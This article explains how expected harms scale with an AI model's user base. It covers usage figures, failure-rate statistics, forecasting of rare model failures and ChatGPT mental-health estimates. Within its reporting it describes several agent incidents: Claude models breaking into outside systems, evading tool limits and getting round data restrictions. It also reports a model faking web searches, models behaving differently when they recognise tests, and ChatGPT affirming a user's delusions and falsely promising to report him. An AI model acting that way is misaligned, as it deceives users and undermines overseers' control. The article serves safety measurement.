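# How Safety Burdens and Expected Harms Scale with an AI Model's User Base

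## How user numbers, failure rates and total harm are related

The total harm an AI model causes depends on how often it does something harmful and how much people use it. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in a million messages will give about one such answer a day if it handles a million messages a day, and about 2,500 if it handles 2.5 billion.

That calculation assumes that the rate stays at one in a million as the service grows, which may not happen. People who start using a chatbot late may be more or less vulnerable than the early enthusiasts. A famous service attracts more criminals than an obscure one, but its owner also has more money and data for catching them. Depending on how such effects combine, aggregate harm (the total from all use in a stated period) may grow in proportion to use, faster than use, or more slowly. The same is true of the work of trust and safety,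 the industry's name for the staff and systems that enforce a service's rules and handle abuse.

The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of users or queries. If total harm grows in proportion to users, a company that doubles its users must halve its harm rate to keep the total constant. If harm grows faster than users, the rate per user rises as the user base grows, and the company must also offset that rise.

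### How many people use ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, is the largest service of this kind. OpenAI reported in the first half of 2026 that ChatGPT drew six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next AI app. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its weekly users at 100 million in 2023 and at more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September 2026 developer conference, gives the current figure as 1.2 billion.

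A user base is the number of people or accounts active on a service in a stated week or month. The period matters because someone who opens an app once a month counts in the monthly figure but in only about one weekly figure out of four. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a post from July, reported "more than one billion active users" without giving a period. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users* noted that the company had not specified weekly or monthly users, and that weekly was more likely. The count also included users of every OpenAI product, including the programming agent Codex, according to the AFP report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A month earlier, the market research firm Sensor Tower had estimated one billion monthly users for the ChatGPT app, as reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app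 to reach 1 billion monthly active users*.

It is disputed how many people OpenAI's user figures represent. In early December 2026, social media posts drew new attention to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the footnote explains that OpenAI counts logged-in users by their login and logged-out visitors by their browser cookie. A person therefore counts twice if they have two accounts, visit without logging in from both a phone and a laptop, or clear their cookies between logged-out visits. The researchers acknowledged that this method can overstate the number of distinct people. Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately inflated its figures, and nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many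 people the 1.2 billion represents. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public figures, which matters for measuring growth.

Message counts avoid this problem, since each message counts once whichever account sends it. By July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, according to the study's opening as quoted in National Review. That is about 26 messages per user per week and a little over 2.5 billion a day in total. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of the study from the United Nations University, puts the rate at roughly 29,000 a second. The daily figure was about 451 million in June 2024, according to the Ars Technica article *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, so traffic grew nearly sixfold in about a year.

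These totals are now old. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, breaks messages down by topic and ranks countries by messages per person, but it gives no overall total and leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex. If the 1.2 billion users in September 2026 wrote as much per person as users did in July 2025, they would send about 31 billion messages a week, but this is a guess. The figure of 2.5 billion a day is based on a count, though it is very probably too low by now.

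### Users, queries and agent tasks

Deployment scale, or how much people use a model, can be measured in at least three units: users, queries and agent tasks. A query is a single message that the model answers. An agent task is a job that the model carries out over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. These counts have recently grown at different rates.

Queries can rise without new users, because people who stay with a chatbot write to it more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) examined a 0.1% sample of accounts that adults had opened since mid-October 2025, and found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task. A rush of new sign-ups would temporarily lower the average number of messages per user, since newcomers write less.

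The gap is wider for software that calls the models directly. Altman reported that weekly ChatGPT users rose eightfold between 2023 and October 2025. Over the same period, traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products, rose twentyfold, from 300 million to 6 billion tokens a minute. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.) By the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 15 billion tokens a minute and 900 million weekly users, which was 2.5 times as many tokens as in October 2025 but only an eighth more users. People who use the models through the API are customers of other companies, so a count of ChatGPT users may not include them.

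Agents further weaken the relationship between the number of users and the amount of use. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) gave Codex's user count for March 2026. By late September, Codex and a newer agent product, ChatGPT Work, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Part of that increase comes from including a second product. Even the larger figure is less than 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but those users may account for a far greater share of what the models do. OpenAI itself is an extreme case. Agentic work through Codex accounted for 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens in July 2026, and *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) put its research organisation's use at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A safety team there that counted only users would record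 a few thousand employees and miss nearly all of the activity.

The right unit for counting failures depends on the harm. Mental health crises are better counted by the user, since one person's crisis can span many messages. Wrong advice about a drug dose is better counted by the query, and a deleted database by the agent task.

### The linear baseline

The simplest model of harm multiplies three numbers:

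expected harm in a period = users × queries per user × harm per query

"Expected" is used in the statistical sense, meaning an average over many repetitions. Harm per query is the probability that a query ends in a failure, multiplied by the average damage when one does. In July 2025, 700 million users were sending about 26 messages each per week. If one message in a million led to a failure, a rate invented for this example, those users would encounter about 18,000 failures a week. Twice as many users would encounter about 36,000, if everything else stayed the same.

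The formula holds even when a single bad update causes thousands of failures at once, because averages add up whether or not the failures are related. Links between failures instead change how much the total varies from week to week. For example, 18,000 failures every week gives the same weekly average as 936,000 failures in one week of the year and none in the other fifty-one. A team staffed for that average will cope with the steady pattern but be overwhelmed when a year's failures arrive in one week.

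The baseline's weak point is its assumption that the last two numbers stay fixed while the first one grows.

### The chance of at least one failure

For some failures the count matters less than whether one happens at all. Suppose each query fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then a query passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, all *N* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and

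chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

while the expected number of failures is simply *Np*. For a failure rate of one in a million the two behave as follows.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100%, for any practical purpose |

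In the top rows, ten times as many queries brings about ten times the expected number of failures and ten times the chance of at least one. Further down, the chance in the right-hand column levels off because it cannot exceed 100%, while the expected number keeps rising in proportion to queries. At 29,000 messages a second, ChatGPT in mid-2025 took less than two minutes to reach the number of queries in the 95% row. After that, at least one failure was almost certain, and further growth mainly affected how many people experienced one.

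The right-hand column levels off after a few million queries, but the expected number of everyday harms, *Np*, keeps growing with use. For a disaster so improbable that *Np* stays far below 1 even after a billion queries, the two measures are nearly equal, and both double when use doubles. A safety limit can apply to either measure.

Unlike the baseline, this formula holds only if failures are independent. If all *N* queries fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one failure is *p*, however large *N* is.

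### The scaling exponent

A convenient way to describe growth that may not be linear is a power law:

*H* = *aN*^*b*

In the formula *H* = *aN*^*b*, *H* is aggregate harm, *N* is deployment scale in some stated unit, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the scaling exponent. Harm grows linearly with *N* when *b* is 1, super-linearly when *b* is above 1, and sub-linearly when *b* is below 1. Even small departures from 1 have a large effect when *N* increases greatly. When a service grows from a million users to a billion, an exponent of 1 multiplies harm by 1,000, an exponent of 1.2 by nearly 4,000, and an exponent of 0.8 by about 250. Harm per user rises about fourfold in the second case and falls to about a quarter in the third.

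Given harm and scale on two dates, the exponent *b* is the logarithm of harm's growth factor divided by the logarithm of scale's growth factor. If harm triples while users double, *b* is about 1.6. The result is easy to misread for three reasons.

Whether harm appears to grow faster than use can depend on the unit in which use is measured. Between 2023 and October 2025, API tokens rose twentyfold and ChatGPT users eightfold. If harm had risen in strict proportion to API tokens, its exponent would be 1 against tokens and about 1.4 against users, even though the harm per token had stayed the same.

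Miscounting users can also distort the estimate of *b* if the percentage error changes over time. If the reported figure is always 20% too high, the error changes the constant *a* but not *b*. OpenAI's figures may have a changing error, because it is unclear when the company began to include logged-out visitors. Suppose that reported users and harmful events both rise eightfold, which looks linear. If the number of actual people rose only sixfold, the exponent per person is 1.16.

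The last difficulty is that services change in other ways as they grow. ChatGPT in 2026 runs on different models from ChatGPT in 2023, with different safeguards and features. An exponent fitted to those years reflects these changes as well as growth, and separating the effect of growth requires further evidence.

### What a clean test can rule out

Before release, a company has to estimate a model's failure rate from tests, because it doesn't yet have billions of real messages to measure. If it runs *n* test queries and sees no failures, the true rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

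If a model shows no failures in *n* tests, its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from ruling out every failure rate that would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

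Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, the true number of failures could be anywhere from zero to 750,000 a day. For a service with a million messages a day, the same test result would put the upper limit at 300. To lower the limit to one failure a day at ChatGPT's volume, a company would need 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of that traffic.

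Even that bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the test queries are a fair sample of what real users will write and that somebody recognises every failure. Some methods can forecast rare failures from small tests before any have been observed, but they need assumptions beyond those of the rule of three.

### What growth can change in the baseline

The makeup of a model's user base changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male, that the gap has since narrowed dramatically, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. OpenAI reported that by June 2026 more than half of active adult users wrote mainly in a language other than English, and that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained the most in relative share since July 2023. OpenAI's figures leave out users under 18, so they don't show whether the share of minors has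 changed.

A change in the mix of users can make total harm grow faster or slower than the number of users, even if the model stays the same. Suppose users in two groups send messages equally often, but the first group encounters one harmful failure per million messages and the second encounters three, perhaps because the safeguards work less well in its language. If the second group grows from a tenth of users to half, the average rate rises from 1.2 to 2 per million. If the total number of users also grows tenfold, harm grows nearly seventeenfold, which gives a scaling exponent of about 1.2. If the safer group's share had grown instead, the exponent would have been below 1.

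Attackers are users too, but their number does not necessarily rise with the number of other users. It may depend more on what the model can do for them than on how many other people use it. A single determined attacker can also send thousands of queries.

Whether failures are independent also depends on how a service is built. If a million users share the same model, memory feature and update schedule, one fault can affect all of them at once.

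The number of users also affects safeguards, the measures that block, detect or punish harmful use. A larger service gives its owner more examples of abuse to learn from, and each fix protects more people for the same money. But if traffic grows tenfold and the company hires no more reviewers, its reviewers can give each message only a tenth of the scrutiny, unless software makes up the difference.

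## Rare model failures and the number of queries

A test of a few thousand queries will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chatbot that is likely to obey a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred.

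By the rule of three, a company needs 3 million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs fewer tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They reasoned that even when a model refuses a dangerous request, researchers can measure how close it came to complying. With enough of these measurements, researchers might be able to predict how badly the model will fail on a much larger set of queries.

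### Elicitation probability

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. If three of 10,000 answers to a query contain dangerous instructions, its elicitation probability for that behaviour is about 0.0003. In an ordinary test, with one answer per query, that query would almost certainly appear safe.

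Such queries are common, at least for small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that anyone can download on 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

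An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. An error rate that high is unlikely, because the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, which implies fewer than about one false alarm per 50,000 answers. If it was about as reliable with the other models, false alarms explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

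### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of *n* queries, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, to define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the *n* probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. It counts the queries that produce the bad behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

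Aggregate risk is a probability, not a total. It generalises the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* to queries with different failure rates. The expected number of failures is the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

The measures can differ widely for the same set of queries. Suppose 999 of 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the remaining one has a probability of one half. The worst-query risk is then 50%, and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.3 is 0.1%. The aggregate risk is slightly higher than the worst-query risk, at about 55%, because any of the other 999 queries could also produce a failure.

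Small probabilities of failure across many queries can add up to a high aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues found in their data that a model could be almost certain to release harmful information at least once, even though no single query reliably obtained it.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

The forecast starts by converting each test query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

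ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The logarithms are natural. Elicitation probabilities can be as small as one in a trillion and cannot exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. The score has no upper or lower limit. A probability of six in a million gives a score of about −2.5, one half gives 0.4, and 99% gives 4.6.

The next step is to keep only the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about ten in 1,000 as high as the tenth. Jones and colleagues then fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

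log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extending the line until the share falls to 1/*n* gives the forecast score ψ for the riskiest of *n* queries, which *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts back to a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that −log *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has *p* = e^−12, and the riskiest in 1,000 has *p* = e^−9. Then −log *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 12 to 9. It will fall by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase, reaching 6.75 at 10,000 queries.

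| Number of queries | −log *p* of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 3.80 | 2.2% |
| 10 million | 2.85 | 5.8% |
| 100 million | 2.14 | 12% |
| 1 billion | 1.60 | 20% |

If a developer tested 1,000 queries, the model would fail on the worst of them about once in 8,000 tries. Among a billion queries, the model is forecast to fail on the worst one about once in five tries.

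The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of random quantity, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard forms. When that form is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel form partly by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as developers use more computing power to train it. The analogy doesn't prove that the Gumbel form applies, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

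### What grows in proportion to queries

If the mix of queries stays the same, the expected number of failures follows the linear baseline, however rare the failures are. If the curve in the table describes the whole mix, the average elicitation probability is about 0.94 per million. A million queries would then produce about one failure on average, and a billion about 940.

Worst-query risk grows differently from the expected count. It rises twentyfold between 100 and 1,000 queries, but less than twofold between 100 million and a billion, because a probability can't exceed 1. It also matters because the expected count doesn't account for people reusing queries. Someone who discovers a query that works one time in five can repeat it or post it online, after which it is no longer rare.

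Small tests can make linear growth look super-linear. In the example, about two-thirds of all failures come from the riskiest 0.1% of queries. A test of 1,000 queries includes on average one query from that group, and usually not one of the worst, so it will tend to underestimate the average failure rate. When the company releases the model and it receives billions of queries, failures will seem to have grown faster than use, even though the average failure rate hasn't changed. A scaling exponent calculated from a small trial and a full release could exceed 1 for this reason alone.

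### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a Claude model wrote 100,000 different queries meant to elicit the information. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same pool. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after safety training.

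In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one particular sentence containing the harmful information. This made the experiment practical, because researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence directly, without sampling thousands of answers. It also made the probabilities very small, because a model can reveal the same information in many other words, which didn't count.

For comparison, the researchers used a simpler forecast, the log-normal method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. They measured average forecast errors in powers of ten, and the table gives these errors as factors.

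| Measure | Average error of the ten-query forecast | Average error of the log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of about 50 | factor of about 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of about 6 | factor of about 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

The ten-query forecast was clearly better on all three, but a factor of 50 is a large error. For worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses were between two tiny probabilities, and the average absolute errors were all below two percentage points. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the ten-query forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal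 forecast. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per topic and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. They forecast whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

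They also looked at users with no harmful intent. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, such as telling it to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points compared with 18. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do as a working agent.

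The method is hard to use on full answers because estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weights correct for the alteration, so the average still estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with about 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than repetition requires. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate such probabilities precisely and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues'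 forecast.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A test set with only one phrasing of each request may therefore miss a phrasing that elicits the failure, even if the set covers every topic.

### From 1,000 test queries to billions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on increases in the number of queries of up to 1,000-fold. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 would be a 2.5-million-fold increase. They expected the method to extend to that scale but didn't test it, because checking its answer would have required billions of queries.

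If the line stays straight, a moderate error in its slope has a limited effect on the forecast. In the worked example, −log *p* shrinks by 25% with each tenfold increase in queries, and the riskiest of a billion queries has an elicitation probability of about 20%. That probability would be about 9% if −log *p* shrank by 20% each time, and about 35% if it shrank by 30%. The developer would see a serious problem in any of the three forecasts.

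A bigger danger is that real traffic contains kinds of queries that the test set lacks. In the main experiments of Jones and colleagues, one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, and both the test set and the "deployment" set were random draws from that pool. Real users change what they ask as models improve, and an attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal is not choosing queries at random. Jones and colleagues said they had not studied either case.

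Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real users' prompts, using ones marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and their forecast of the riskiest prompt's risk was too low by a factor of about 60.

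Their mathematical analysis helps to explain why the forecast did worse here. They split its error into several parts:

- Chance variation in the ten highest scores affects every model, and under the usual way of assigning rarities it tends to make the forecast too high. This fits the finding that only 34% of the original worst-query forecasts were too low.
- If the true relationship curves, a straight line will miss in a direction that depends on the curve.
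- If the test set happens to contain none of a rare, high-risk kind of query, the forecast will tend to be too low, because the ten points come entirely from safer kinds.

Better curve-fitting can't fix the last problem if the common queries hold no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed training the model itself until small samples gave accurate forecasts of its worst behaviour. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error about threefold.

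A model trained this way might learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer. For example, the password measure looked only at the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained one in none. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it's unknown whether the method works on the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

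### Replaying real conversations

A company that runs a large service can avoid some of these problems by testing new models on its past traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour before and after.

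Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts based on recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, far less than the typical error in the experiments of Jones and colleagues. But their task was easier, because they mostly forecast failures common enough to appear in their sample, while Jones and colleagues forecast failures after seeing none in their tests.

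For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It was more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such cases. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over 100 million replies, that would mean 35,200 cases instead of 1,700. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test setup and the live service.

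Their data also suggest that the mix of queries changes over time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during those periods may explain part of this variation. Even so, a company can't assume that a rate measured in one month will hold in the next, whatever happens to its user numbers.

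Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely take them for tests. When asked to classify records of its own work, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Its reasoning also referred to the oversight process hundreds of times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it behaves with users, however many queries the test includes.

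Simulations can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They set a threshold of about 3 in 100,000 for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. On a service that gives a billion replies a day, a problem just below that threshold could occur nearly 30,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a method called RARETRAP to estimate the probability of rare, severe behaviour without access to a model's internal workings.

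### Unintended actions by Claude agents

Companies have started to report rare failures in AI agents, but a count of incidents gives a rate only if the company also says how many runs it searched. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups the actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. The report's introduction gives neither the number of cases nor the number of runs searched, so readers can't use it to estimate the harm rate.

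A month earlier, Anthropic had reported how many transcripts it searched for more serious incidents. Its September assessment described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, first with a scan for signs of internet access and then by having Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity.

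Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from situations where such a break-in was unlikely or impossible. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three of the incidents, or about one in 47,000. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%.

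The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found a high rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs (21%). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were switched off. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

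In Jones and colleagues' terms, these incidents came from rare queries with high elicitation probabilities, rather than from a tiny chance of failure in any conversation. Their number should therefore grow with the number of agents that companies place in similar situations, and the total number of Claude users or queries may be a poor guide to it. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

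The incidents also show that a test set can miss a whole kind of task. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The company has since added one but expects that its tests still have other gaps.

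## Mental health crises among users

Some people who open a chatbot are already suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality. If they make up a fixed share of users, their number grows in proportion to the user base, whichever model the company runs. The model's answers partly determine what happens to them, and the company can change how the model answers.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of weekly users and messages that showed signs of three problems. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on the 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week.

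| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the groups together would overstate the total number of people. At 1.2 billion weekly users, the same shares would give 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups.

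At the mid-2025 average of 26 messages per user per week, the estimates imply that users with signs of psychosis or mania send an average of about four messages a week showing those signs. If a company reported only the share of messages with these signs, the problem would look one-seventh as common as it is among users.

### How OpenAI measured rare conversations

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and used an automated system to look for them. Any such system misses some people in crisis and flags some who are not. When the condition is rare, people flagged by mistake can make up most of the estimate.

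Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 560 people correctly and 999 wrongly, or 0.16% of users, more than double the true 0.07%. If engineers reduce the false alarms to one in 10,000 and users' conditions stay the same, the flagged share falls to 0.066%.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. It did not publish its error rates or explain whether it had corrected the estimates for them. It called the shares its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially. The estimates are good enough to show that the weekly number of people is in the hundreds of thousands, but a later increase from 0.07% to 0.10% would not by itself be evidence that the problem is getting worse.

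### Distress, poor responses and harm

The shares in the table describe users' mental state. They don't show how many people got a poor response from ChatGPT, such as one that affirmed a delusion, or how many people's mental health ChatGPT made worse. News reports often confuse these three quantities.

A person in distress may get a good response, or may ignore a poor one. The harm a model causes is how much worse off someone is than they would have been without it. Some of that harm may fall on people who showed no signs of distress at first, so a count of users who arrived in crisis would not include them.

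Allan Brooks's case shows that a chatbot's poor responses can continue for weeks. In May 2025 ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, analysed more than a million words of their conversations in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the episode, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation on to the company for review.

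Brooks's transcripts are strong evidence of poor responses and fairly strong evidence of harm, but we can't estimate a rate from one case. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can find only the cases that come to light, so the true number is surely higher, though some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. In MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health said that adverse events should surprise no one when 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent.

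Courts are now considering whether chatbots caused users' crises. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and PolitiFact reported that seven other parties sued in November. Families have also sued Google. Both companies deny that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

Chatbots may also prevent harm. A survey described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) found that almost half of adult generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help. If good responses keep some of them safe, a model that ended every such conversation could do more harm than one that occasionally answered badly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a chatbot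 that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may leave that person feeling abandoned and less willing to seek help. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the net effect.

### How often old and new models responded well

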